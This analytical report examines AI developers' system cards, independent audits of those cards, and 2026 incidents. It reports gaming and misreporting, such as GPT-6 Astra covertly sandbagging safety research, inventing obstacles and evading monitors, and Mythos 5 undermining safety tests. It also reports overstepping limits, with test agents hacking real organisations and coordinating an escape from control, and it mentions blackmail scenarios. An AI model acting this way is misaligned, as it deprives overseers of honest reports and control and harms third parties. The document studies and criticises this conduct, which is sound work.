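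Johnston acknowledged some room for dispute, because the framework refers to flaws "of all severity levels" and the ones used in July may not have been severe enough. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the rating. It is also unclear from the attack which of the two models carried out the hardest steps. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* notes that OpenAI has identified the stronger model only as pre-release. If that model carried out most of the attack, the High rating in Sol's card could still be correct.

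### Incidents at Anthropic, Google and Meta

The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed break-ins of their own days after OpenAI did. AWP also names Google and reports that all the cases happened during tests.

Anthropic's case is the easiest to compare with the cards. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026, in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, that the models involved were Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model. The tests were misconfigured and went back to April. These accounts do not name Google's or Meta's models, so nobody can use the accounts to check a particular card from either company.

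California alleges that OpenAI's models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June. In September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with websites run by the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, as CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports.

| Incident in 2026 | Model | Card at the time |
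|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Published the same month |
| Hugging Face, July | Unreleased OpenAI model | None |
| Three organisations, from April | Claude Opus 4.7 | Depends on the date of the breach |
| Three organisations, from April | Claude Mythos 5 | None before 9 June |
| Three organisations, from April | Internal Anthropic model | None |
| Other companies' systems | Google and Meta models, unnamed | Unclear |
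| Australian and US government sites | OpenAI models, unnamed | Unclear |

OpenAI told the attorney general that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK stresses that these are the company's own reports, not confirmed cyberattacks. The count would be more useful with the total number of test runs, because 80 failures in a thousand runs would be alarming, while 80 in a hundred million could be consistent with the low rates of misconduct in OpenAI's cards.

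### When a card is wrong, absent or about something else

A mismatch between a card and a model's later behaviour doesn't necessarily mean the card was wrong. For the unreleased models in the table, developers had made no public claim that the behaviour could contradict. They may have had internal test results that predicted the trouble, or no test results at all.

In other cases the real-world setting differed from those the cards had tested. A company that tests a model's hacking skills tells it to attack something, often with the usual refusals switched off. If the test network is supposed to be closed but is connected to the internet, the model may attack a real target while following its instructions as it understands them. This may have happened in Anthropic's misconfigured tests. The blackmail and escape scenarios in Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4 card would have been a poor guide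 to behaviour in those tests, because the scenarios tested how a model responds to a threat to itself. OpenAI's replays of its employees' coding tasks are also very different from a hacking contest among hundreds of agents.

Differences in setting can also make a card too pessimistic. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ* describes an OpenAI article of 3 December on the limits of fixed tests. In one study, models that reasoned more about how they would be graded obeyed warnings more often in real work than in similar tests. OpenAI concluded that passing fixed tests doesn't guarantee good behaviour in unfamiliar situations, and that developers need to combine such tests with monitoring of real use and deliberate attempts to provoke misconduct.

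GPT-6 Astra is the best example of a released model whose card missed something. OpenAI had reported in September that when testers told Astra to underperform, it could do so without OpenAI's monitors noticing. OpenAI's researchers later found Astra doing poor work on safety research without being told to. thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* recounts that the model added unnecessary preliminary steps, gave up on solutions that worked, and reported obstacles that didn't exist or that it had caused itself. OpenAI's monitors did not flag this behaviour as misalignment.

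OpenAI then gave Astra matched coding tasks and described them either as safety research or as work on making models more capable. Astra met about 10 per cent of the hidden marking criteria under the safety description and about 16 per cent under the capability description. Telling it to be careful widened the gap by half. GPT-5.6 Sol had not behaved this way.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute took the finding as a sign that OpenAI does not understand what is happening inside its models and should back off from letting them build their successors. Marcus Williams of OpenAI offered a simpler explanation, that Astra treats such tasks as dubious but avoids refusing openly. His explanation fits fairly well with the effect of telling Astra to be careful. The finding still isn't harmless, as Williams himself said, because the behaviour slows safety research whatever the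 reason for it.

The figures in the Astra card may be accurate. The replays counted only misconduct that a monitor could recognise, and a model that quietly does a bad job gives a monitor little to detect. The omission is still serious, because a developer that relies on Astra for safety research could end up with weaker tests of the next model.

### Why release-day cards miss internal use

A developer finishes a system card when it is ready to sell a model. By then, staff may have used the model for weeks and given it access to company code before anyone had measured all its abilities. The risk of the model itself causing harm can be highest during this period, and the public learns about this internal use only afterwards, if at all.

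In its February card, OpenAI warned that strong hacking skills could remove a major obstacle for a model inclined to copy itself out of the company or sabotage research. It responded by speeding up work on internal monitoring and tests. The warning was sound, but outsiders could not tell from a card for one public model whether that work kept pace with later models.

Many of the relevant facts concern OpenAI's decisions and its test environment rather than the model. Not For Private Gain lists decisions that OpenAI staff had to make before and during the July events, such as whether to supervise a model of unknown ability, what to do on discovering that agents were coordinating an escape, and how soon to resume testing after a partial repair. In a letter of 4 August, state attorneys general made the more basic complaint that OpenAI had not confirmed that its isolated test environment really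 was isolated (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). Even a perfect set of scores for GPT-5.6 Sol would not have revealed a hole in that environment.

The law had the same gap. The Next Web reports that the July break-ins triggered none of SB 53's disclosure rules. On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive called for companies to be forced to disclose hacks by their agents. On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation. Its proposal covered only conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose that organisation's confidential information, so it would not cover sabotage of a developer's own research.

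Even the public can end up using a model without its own card. On 12 February, Google released an updated Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini reasons for longer. It scored 84.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a set of reasoning puzzles, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked about safety tests, Google replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied, then added that it had done further tests. A week later, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a new card. Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had already been running on the new model. The jump in score makes that plausible but doesn't prove it, because more computing time can also raise a score.

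### What the developers changed

The GPT-6 Astra card was OpenAI's first for a flagship model after the attack. Its tests of blocked commands, access errors and forbidden targets address the kind of conduct seen in July. These tests measure the model's restraint but don't show whether the environment would contain the model if that restraint failed.

METR's evaluation in the September card for Claude Opus 5.5 also doesn't show whether Anthropic's own test machines are sealed off from the internet, because METR accessed the model remotely.

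OpenAI has also begun to publish reports of incidents separately from its cards. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, of 16 September, sets out how the company will track, investigate and disclose incidents, and came with six reports on behaviour from the previous six months. Such reports suit the problem better than cards do, because they can appear whenever something goes wrong and can cover models that never reach the public. The finding about Astra and safety research appeared in a report of this kind. But the scheme is voluntary, so readers can't take the absence of a report as evidence that nothing happened.

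The card for a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, has a section on internal deployment. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a post in the newsletter thezvi, describes OpenAI's internal controls as similar to those for outside users. OpenAI also rated the model High for AI self-improvement and called it the first model at that level to be deployed externally. That wording leaves open whether the company was already using another such model internally. GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports and, in some tests, was better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning.

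### California's lawsuit

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that he called the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable" because the company had chosen to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he also alleges OpenAI ignored or missed signs of the escape while assuring the public that it tested its models under strict controls.

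Bonta relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, both much older than SB 53, so the case may not settle the argument over GPT-5.3-Codex. It could still affect system cards, because part of his claim is that OpenAI's safety statements misled the public, and a card is one of the main places where a developer makes such statements.

OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports it has published since July. The incidents at Anthropic, Google and Meta support the claim that the problem is industry-wide, but they are a poor answer to the charge that OpenAI misled the public. That charge depends on what the company knew and what it said.

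Some observers distrust the developers' new openness. The Next Web cites the journalist Pranav Dixit's view that OpenAI gets to advertise how good its unreleased models are at hacking and then take credit for slowing them down. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, said companies can't complain about an irresponsible race while fighting sensible rules. A Google DeepMind employee was more generous and called the break-ins a wake-up call to make training environments more secure.

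The state is asking for penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, each defendant would owe $200,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. More importantly, Bonta wants the court to order changes to how OpenAI tests and monitors its models, and to make the company give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

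## Independent reviews that score or audit the cards

Researchers who review system cards work mostly from what the companies publish, and their conclusions depend heavily on what they decide to look for. They can't demand internal documents or question staff under oath, as lawyers could in California's case against OpenAI. If that case goes to trial, a court may have to decide whether the company's safety statements were true.

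### Expert grades

The AI Safety Index covers much more than system cards. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes it. For the July 2026 edition, the institute's staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June and sorted it under 37 indicators. Seven outside experts then gave each company letter grades in the areas they knew best. The institute averaged the grades and kept the individual ones confidential, so readers can't tell how much the experts disagreed.

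The index's section on risk assessment is the part closest to system cards. The experts considered which dangerous capabilities a company had tested for, how well it had elicited them, and whether it had run trials measuring how much a model helps people do harm. They also considered outside testing, independent review of the company's own tests, and rewards for people who report flaws.

| Company | Risk assessment, December 2025 | Risk assessment, July 2026 | AI research tests for the flagship model |
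|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | B | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C+ | Yes |
| Meta | D | D+ | Yes |
| xAI | D | D− | None mentioned |
| Z.ai | D+ | F | None mentioned |
| Alibaba Cloud | D | F | None mentioned |
| DeepSeek | D | F | None mentioned |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | None mentioned |

The Future of Life Institute used the same six risk-assessment indicators in December, but two of the eight experts on its panel have since left and a new one has joined. Part of the drop in Anthropic's and OpenAI's scores may therefore come from different graders rather than worse tests. The July panel complained that no company had run a human trial with its current flagship model and that almost none had obtained a truly independent review.

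Some changes in letter grade mean very little. The institute appears to round scores down. OpenAI's overall grade fell from C+ to C because its score went from 2.31 to 2.28, on a scale where an A is 4. xAI's score fell much further, from 1.17 to 0.65, but a score of 0.7 would have earned it a D− instead of an F.

The evidence the institute gave its experts is more useful on autonomy than the grades are. Meta's entry shows how much its reporting has changed since the Llama 4 card. The company tested Muse Spark on software engineering, machine learning and complete research tasks. It ran each task in one benchmark ten times, and blocked internet access in another so the model couldn't look up solutions. Meta concluded that the model was too limited for the long, creative work that could speed up AI development beyond the company's ability to evaluate it.

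The entry for xAI describes Grok 4.1, a model from November 2025, although xAI's card for Grok 4.20 was dated 7 April, well before the cut-off. Using the newer card might have helped xAI in other areas, but not on AI research, which neither card covers.

### What the companies told the graders

The Future of Life Institute also sent the companies a survey, and five of the nine answered, in some cases with details that help to interpret the cards. OpenAI disclosed that outsiders finished testing its model only after broad internal use, too late for their findings to influence that use. The institute wrote that no other company had disclosed this timing, but its own evidence sheet also gives the timing for Meta, whose outside tests came before broad internal use.

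Meta, which had not answered the previous survey, answered this one and rose from sixth place to fourth. xAI stopped answering and fell from fourth to seventh. Completing the survey is one of the indicators, though it isn't the only reason for these moves. Another indicator is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe and controllable. A company could reject that policy position and still publish excellent cards.

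The experts objected that OpenAI and Google DeepMind pay some of their outside testers. OpenAI says it offers payment to all of them, that some decline, and that the money never depends on the results. Google gave a similar assurance. Both companies also told the institute that they have the final say over what their cards include about the testers' findings. This matters more to readers than the payments, because a company can leave out an unwelcome result whether or not it paid the tester.

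### How xAI can score 80 per cent and an F

Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) seem to reach the opposite conclusion about xAI in *AI Transparency Atlas*. They scored the documentation of 50 models for completeness. xAI was among the highest-scoring developers, at about 80 per cent, alongside Anthropic and Microsoft. Most developers scored below 60 per cent.

The scoring is fully automated. For each item on a list, a program searches the web for what the developer has published, including blog posts and code repositories as well as cards. Three language models label the information in the search results "detailed", "mentioned" or "absent", and the majority label is used. The items have different weights, which add up to 100. Scoring all 50 models cost less than three dollars.

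The list explains most of the disagreement. It has items for chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, jailbreaks, refusals and deception, all of which xAI writes about, but none for AI research, self-copying, sabotage or long tasks, so xAI loses no points for leaving them out. If the developer of Heron, the invented model, wrote a detailed passage on every item, it would get full marks without running any tests of AI research. The weights are also debatable, since a description of the model's architecture earns up to four points, the same as an account of whether the model deceives people.

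The Future of Life Institute's experts read the card for Grok 4.1, one of the documents Mamirov and colleagues also reviewed. The experts asked whether the tests were good enough and whether bad results would change a release decision. Their F also covers matters outside any card, such as weak governance and reports that people had used Grok to make sexual images of minors, so the fairest comparison with the 80 per cent is xAI's D− for risk assessment. The gap is still large, but the two results are compatible because a company can write something under nearly every heading and still test too little.

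The Atlas is useful for finding out with little effort which subjects developers avoid. The 50 models lost more points on deception than on any other item. Each could earn four points for it, and together they lost 148 of the 200 available, or 74 per cent. Deception is also the item closest to the behavioural side of autonomy risk.

The individual scores deserve less trust. Three language models that read the same search results can all make the same mistake, so their agreement doesn't show that a label is right. The researchers also refer to 23 items in their description of the method but list 36.

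### Checklists for how developers report tests

*Audit Cards*, by Staufer and colleagues, rates 20 evaluation reports against a more demanding checklist, which covers how a developer ran a test as well as whether it reported one. The checklist is based on 25 earlier papers and interviews with experts. The reports averaged 0.86 out of 2. The lowest average, 0.15, was for integrity, which here means explaining how the evaluators were chosen and paid. Seventeen of the 20 reports had nothing on this.

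Outside evaluators did not do much better than the companies. METR's three reports averaged between 0.78 and 0.89, about the same as OpenAI's cards for o1 and o3-mini, so commercial secrecy can't be the only cause of thin reporting. Evaluators also earn credit on the checklist for being candid about weaknesses. For example, they would get full marks for the item on review if they wrote that nobody had reviewed their work and explained why.

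The most detailed checklist covers chemical and biological risks. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compared the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with a reporting standard called STREAM. Usually two of the three reviewers assessed each test independently, and then all three settled any disagreements. They sent their findings to the companies' safety teams and considered objections before finalizing the review.

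Eight of the 23 criteria considered were each fully met by at least one test in one of the reports, and seven were not even partly met by any test. No company had given an example question, fully described its elicitation, or specified a result that would have proved its conclusion wrong.

Two of their examples show how missing details can obscure a model's abilities. Google had compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with its own earlier models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, the model outperformed the experts on three of six tests and roughly matched them on the others, though the experts had taken a harder version of one test. OpenAI had reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59 per cent on a virology test in which the model picks one answer. On a harder version, which requires the model to pick every correct answer, o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 scored 35. The easier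 version was probably too close to saturation to show the improvement.

STREAM's first version does not cover autonomy, but most of its questions would suit autonomy tests. OpenAI's debugging test for GPT-6 Astra and Google's use of RE-Bench would both fail the question about which result would rule a capability in or out. STREAM also has questions about how long staff had to interpret the results before release and whether they disagreed. The answers would have been valuable for Claude Mythos Preview, for which Anthropic relied on its officer's judgement.

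A version of STREAM for autonomy would need extra questions about the agent's tools, time limit and computing budget, and about whether the company tested the model that its own staff use. It would also need to cover staff surveys and staged scenarios, because STREAM's first version leaves out human trials and red-teaming (open-ended attempts to provoke dangerous behaviour).

### Agents without their own cards

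Most cards describe a model, but a user who hands over a task relies on an agent, which also has tools, memory and permissions. According to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, researchers on the 2025 AI Agent Index looked for 45 pieces of information on each of 30 agents, using public sources and correspondence with developers. They found that developers had disclosed safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four of the 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy.

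Four of the 30 agents had their own system cards: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. The developers of 25 agents had disclosed no internal safety results, and 23 agents had no data from outside testing. Agents that browse the web for a user had the largest gaps, with 64 per cent of the safety information missing. These agents also had the most autonomy, and some can make purchases or use the user's accounts.

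A system card for the underlying model is a poor guide to a product built around it, though agent developers can reply that the company behind the model has already tested it. Leon Staufer, who led the index, told the University of Cambridge that critical behaviour comes from the agent's planning, tools, memory and policies as well as from the model. Elicitation results support him, since a better scaffold more than doubled Claude Opus 4.6's score on Anthropic's kernel task. The index includes only agents from developers valued at more than a billion dollars, and it excludes improvements made after December 2025.

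### When two organisations report the same score

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) covers a much larger sample of about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. For 96.5 per cent of the results, the report left out at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the limit on answer length. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported a result, the outsiders gave the settings 16.6 per cent of the time and the developers never did.

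Only one party had reported a score for 98.2 per cent of model-benchmark pairs. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5 per cent cutoff in about half of cases. Different prompts or tools can produce different scores, so these differences don't mean that anyone reported a false number. But they do make a single score an unreliable basis for a close judgement, such as whether a model falls just below a threshold.

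These are mostly ordinary benchmarks, and the researchers rely on a community database, so they may count a setting as missing when the developer published it elsewhere. Autonomy tests are probably harder to check. OpenAI takes its debugging problems from its own research, and most of Anthropic's internal benchmarks are private, so outsiders can't run these tests to check the scores.

### Does the conclusion follow from the evidence?

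A checklist can show that a system card has all its parts, but someone has to follow the argument to see whether those parts support its conclusion. Zach Stein-Perlman tracked companies' safety claims on AISafetyClaims.org, which he last updated in September 2025. The Future of Life Institute credits this site and another of his as inspirations.

On a close reading, the reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic published in spring 2025 mostly fail to support their safety claims, including claims that were probably true. The companies published scores and a conclusion but left out the reasoning that connects them. OpenAI wrote that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, but did not explain how it reached this judgment or what score would have shown that the models could already give such help. Google concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not consistently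 get someone through the critical stages of making a weapon, but did not make clear whether a model that outperformed experts could still be safe.

Anthropic judged Claude Sonnet 4 to be below its threshold for biological weapons and repeatedly pointed out that it was weaker than Claude Opus 4. But Anthropic thought Opus 4 might be dangerous, and a model weaker than a dangerous one can still be dangerous. Anthropic's later comparisons between its models on AI research are sounder in this respect, because it had placed the stronger model below the relevant threshold.

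The companies have some excuse for withholding details of their biology tests, because a full account of what a model can't do might help someone build a weapon. That doesn't excuse withholding the score that would change the company's conclusion, and the excuse is weaker still for tests of AI research. Publishing that score would take almost no effort. Better elicitation takes more work, but it matters too, because outsiders have sometimes got much higher scores from a model than its developer did.

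Some later autonomy reporting does include the reasoning. For example, Anthropic named the staff survey as its main evidence on Claude Opus 4.6, so METR could criticize the survey directly.

### Simula's reading of the Mythos 5 card

*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian institute Simula, compares Anthropic's latest card with four of its earlier cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. The researchers did not test the models. They wanted to find out how much of the June 2026 card an outsider could verify.

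Simula's analysis found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results, which depended on Anthropic's internal test software, large computing budgets or settings that customers can't use. When the analysis was published, Anthropic had shut down both models worldwide to comply with an American export order, so customers couldn't run them.

The UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos 5 was about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research tasks, meaning that it worked against attempts to test and evaluate it. Anthropic included this finding, the most relevant to autonomy, in the card. Simula's researchers considered it the clearest case of Anthropic presenting the model as better than the evidence showed, because the company had placed the result inconspicuously under a reassuring headline. They saw similar declines in OpenAI's documentation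 for GPT-5.5 and regarded the problem as industry-wide.

That criticism of emphasis is fair, and Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing the number. Simula's summary gives only the ratio, however, and how alarming a sevenfold rise is depends on whether it was from 0.1 to 0.7 per cent or from 10 to 70 per cent.

The researchers also criticised a background safeguard that lowers the model's performance on advanced tasks without explicitly telling the user. This could mislead outside testers as well as customers. A tester who got a low score on such a task might conclude that the model lacked an ability that Anthropic's safeguard had suppressed.

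Simula found that Anthropic published more than OpenAI and Google about how its models compare with competitors' and about contamination, which occurs when test questions end up in the training data. But it also found that Anthropic had stopped disclosing some details about contamination.

### Whether the numbers are true

None of these reviewers checked whether the figures in the cards are true. The Future of Life Institute says it has to assume companies' official reports are truthful, which it calls a significant limitation. The checklists measure how fully a company describes a test, so a complete description of a faulty test could still score well.

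In February 2026, a reviewer could have confirmed that OpenAI had reported the number of problems in OpenAI-Proof Q&A, their origin and the number of attempts. But only someone with access to the problems could have found the unsolvable ones, which OpenAI disclosed months later.

The reviews also share contributors, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than their number suggests. Staufer led both *Audit Cards* and the AI Agent Index. Anka Reuel co-wrote *Audit Cards* and led *Evaluation Cards*. Michael Riegler led Simula's analysis and contributed to *Evaluation Cards*. The reviews' shared conclusion that companies leave out too much may well be right, but it partly reflects the same people's ideas about what a good report contains.

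One indicator in the Future of Life Institute's index is whether a company has hired outsiders to verify its internal tests of dangerous capabilities. The institute found no mention of such a review for any of the nine companies' flagship models. METR came closest of the reviewers in this section when it spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data later in 2026, but it was studying the pace of the company's research and did not set out to verify a card's scores.

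Illinois will require more from 2028, when large developers must hire an outside auditor every year under SB 315 and give the auditor unredacted versions of everything they publish under the law. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The auditor must judge whether the developer has complied with the law's requirements for its safety framework. An auditor could do that without repeating any tests, though one with full access could at least compare the figures in a card with the company's records.

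## Whether cards can be compared between developers and over time

Accurate figures in three companies' cards would not be enough to show which model was closest to automating AI research, because the companies run different tests, allow different numbers of attempts and set their thresholds in different places. Each company also changes its methods between releases.

### Three cards from early 2026

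Between February and April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each released a leading model and concluded that its ability to do AI research was below the company's threshold. Their arguments for this conclusion differ even more than the lengths of their system cards. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.7 has 231 pages. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) has nine, and it refers readers to an older card for much of the detail.

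| | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Equal to a capable mid-career research engineer | Replaces all research staff at a competitive cost, or dramatically speeds up AI progress | Substantially speeds up AI research, or automates it |
| Main evidence | Monorepo-Bench, MLE-Bench, research debugging, OpenAI-Proof Q&A | Weaker than Claude Mythos Preview; close to the earlier trend on Anthropic's capability index | RE-Bench |
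| Result | 50.5% on debugging; others mostly in charts | 1.0 point above the trend line | 1.27, where 1 is a strong human solution |
| Result that would change the conclusion | Not stated | A twofold acceleration, not calculated for this model | Not stated |

The three arguments have no tests in common, although MLE-Bench and RE-Bench are both public and any of the companies could have run them. Developers readily use shared benchmarks to market their models. Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) describes a chart in which Anthropic showed Opus 4.7 beating OpenAI's and Google's models on several of them. Even those charts need to be read with care. In its Gemini 2.5 Pro card, Google noted that its rivals had reported their own scores and that the results on SWE-bench Verified came from different scaffolding.

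Anthropic's evidence differs in kind from the other two companies'. A passage of the Opus 4.7 card, quoted in a comment on the LessWrong post *Over eight months of progress in two*, describes a trend line fitted to eight earlier models that rises by about 13.6 index points a year. Opus 4.7 was 1.0 point above the line and Mythos Preview 5.8 points above it, which puts them less than a month and about five months ahead of the trend, respectively. thezvi's *Opus 4.7 Part 1* attributes Mythos Preview's lead to its larger size. These figures can't be converted into a RE-Bench score or a share of bugs fixed. Readers also can't look the models up on Epoch AI's public index, because Anthropic uses an internal version, which it renamed in the Mythos Preview card a day after publication to distinguish the two.

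The verdicts are no easier to compare than the scores. A model that matched a mid-career engineer would cross OpenAI's threshold but could still be far from able to replace Anthropic's whole research staff. The two companies could therefore test the same model and reach opposite verdicts, each correct under its own threshold.

### The newest cards

Repeating the exercise with cards from September and October 2026 gives much the same result.

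| | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | Gemini 4 Argon (Google) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | Five task tests | Trend in the company's capability index | Study of how far AI has automated Google DeepMind's own research |
| Conclusion | Below High | No sustained twofold acceleration | No significant end-to-end acceleration |

The cards' main evidence again includes no shared test. The closest overlap is a task in which a model speeds up the training of a small language model. OpenAI has a test of this kind, NanoGPT, and METR used a low-budget contest with the same aim for its section of the Opus 5.5 card. The testers and budgets were different, so the scores can't be compared.

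Anthropic and Google have both begun to examine whether AI is speeding up their own research. Google reports that AI is not significantly accelerating the whole process but is automating some parts of it, with people still involved. FutureSearch, a forecasting site, reports that Argon's model card lists Google's levels for both acceleration and automation as not reached. Anthropic says Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the work, which may describe a similar situation, but each company studied its own staff with its own method.

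thezvi sees the same move in all the leading companies, from fixed tests to "holistic" assessments, in which staff look at a range of evidence and decide what it amounts to. He thinks this works in a company with a strong safety culture and fails completely in one that only wants to look safe. It also makes comparison harder. Two companies can repeat each other's test, but they can't repeat each other's judgement.

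OpenAI later rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for AI self-improvement, so its verdict now differs from those Anthropic and Google gave their autumn models. That doesn't show that OpenAI's model is better at research, because OpenAI's threshold is lower than Anthropic's.

### One attempt or several

Scores on the same test may not be comparable if developers allow different numbers of attempts. Suppose Heron, the invented model, has a 20 per cent chance of solving a task on each attempt. Its expected score is 20 per cent with one attempt per task, but 83 per cent (1 − 0.8⁸) if it gets eight independent attempts and the developer counts a task as solved when any of them succeeds.

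The number of attempts varies between tests even within the GPT-5.5 card. OpenAI gave the model one attempt at each problem in OpenAI-Proof Q&A and scored a set of hacking exercises on 12 attempts. It counted a simulated network as passed if the model succeeded in at least one of 16 trials. Under that rule, a model with a 5 per cent chance of success per trial would pass a network 56 per cent of the time.

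Outside testers' results in the same card show how much the choice matters. On the hardest short cyber tasks of the UK's AI Security Institute, GPT-5.5 scored 66.7 per cent with one attempt and 90.5 per cent with five. It ranked second among all the models the institute had tested on the first measure and first on the second. (If the attempts had been independent and the tasks equally hard, five attempts would have brought the score above 99 per cent. In practice some tasks stay out of a model's reach however often it tries.)

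The security company Irregular reported results from its 11 multi-stage attack scenarios in two ways. GPT-5.5 solved 7 scenarios at least once, compared with 5 for GPT-5.4, which looks like a modest improvement. GPT-5.5's average success rate was 26 per cent, nearly three times GPT-5.4's 9 per cent.

Whether a test should allow one attempt or several depends on the risk being tested. OpenAI allowed one attempt on a test of hacking websites because it wanted to know how consistent the model was. Defenders can look for large numbers of failed attempts, so a model that succeeds first time is harder to catch. The same reasoning applies to sabotage inside a company, where one clumsy attempt could expose the model. For AI research, several attempts are usually fairer. Anthropic once planned to count a task as passed if the model succeeded once in ten tries, reasoning that a model that succeeds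 10 per cent of the time can probably be improved easily. It later reported results from single attempts.

The way a score is calculated can change which model looks more capable on an autonomy benchmark. Google first put Gemini 2.5 Pro's RE-Bench score at about 0.15. When it recalculated the score to allow for several attempts, it got about 0.72 (0.73 in the card of 9 May). Anthropic had reported 0.24 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on part of the same benchmark. Gemini therefore looked weaker than Claude on Google's first figure but scored three times as high on the second, although neither model had changed. Neither comparison is reliable, because the companies may also have used different tasks.

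### Who runs the test, and on what scale

Anthropic's score of 0.24 for the newer model is less than half the 0.51 that METR had already obtained on the same tasks from an older model, the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet often called Sonnet 3.6. Anthropic's own score for that older model was 0.21. Anthropic's scores for the two models therefore differ by 0.03, while its score for the older model differs from METR's by 0.30, ten times as much.

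Anthropic wrote that differences in infrastructure meant its scores were not directly comparable with METR's, and that it aimed to reduce those differences. The warning was fair, but Anthropic didn't say how much of the gap came from weaker elicitation and how much from a different way of scoring. Weaker elicitation would mean that Anthropic had underestimated its model, while different scoring might mean only that the two figures measured different things. Some of Anthropic's results were also uncertain, since one task had only four runs and the results varied a lot between runs.

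The same result can look more or less impressive depending on the scale used to report it. In one RE-Bench task, the model has to make a fine-tuning program run faster. The original takes 300 seconds and the human reference solution takes 94. Gemini 3.1 Pro cut the time to 47 seconds, which Google DeepMind described as double the human baseline. Under the formula OpenAI uses for NanoGPT, which gives the share of the original time saved, the model would score 84 per cent and the human 69 per cent. Both descriptions are correct, but the model's lead over the human looks smaller in the second.

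A model's name doesn't show which mode or token limit a test used. Google's RE-Bench result for Gemini 3.1 Pro comes from its Deep Think mode. The UK institute let GPT-5.5 use up to 50 million tokens (pieces of text) per attempt on its short tasks and 100 million on its simulated networks, and the results were still improving at those limits. Scores would have been lower with a smaller limit, and nobody knows how much a larger one would have raised them.

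### New categories and broken series

Comparing one developer's cards over time avoids some of these problems, but only while the developer keeps asking the same question.

In April 2025, OpenAI replaced the category "model autonomy" with "AI self-improvement". This ended the series of replication tasks that had been in its cards since GPT-4. Because the two categories assess different things, a low rating after the change can't be treated as a continuation of a low rating before it. OpenAI still reports on some of the subjects it left without a threshold. The GPT-5.5 card includes Apollo Research's results on sandbagging as a "research category update", but OpenAI has not stated a level at which such results would require safeguards.

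Google DeepMind lists four versions of its framework: version 1 in May 2024, version 2 in February 2025, version 3 in September 2025 and version 3.1 in April 2026. Version 2 ended the series of self-replication tests. The tests of stealth and situational awareness that replaced them have continued, but under changing names. Google filed them under "deceptive alignment" for Gemini 2.5 Pro and "misalignment" for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and by the time of the Argon report they were part of a chapter called "Loss of Control". The framework's levels changed too. Version 3 had separate sets of levels for misuse, AI research and misalignment. Version 3.1 put AI research and misalignment in one chapter and gave stealth and situational awareness a level of their own.

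A reader who knows the names can follow the tests through these changes, but the verdicts are harder to follow. Google DeepMind (2025) wrote that it had "sharpened" the definitions of its critical levels in version 3, so a verdict of "not reached" may refer to a different threshold before and after September 2025, even if the level's name is the same.

Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite had a larger effect because it raised the threshold, which had been the ability to do an entry-level researcher's work. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the reasoning for the old threshold was that a model unable to do even that job was very unlikely to automate any kind of research. A model can be below the new threshold and still do a great deal of research, so "not crossed" is less reassuring in the Mythos Preview card than in the Opus 4.6 card two months earlier.

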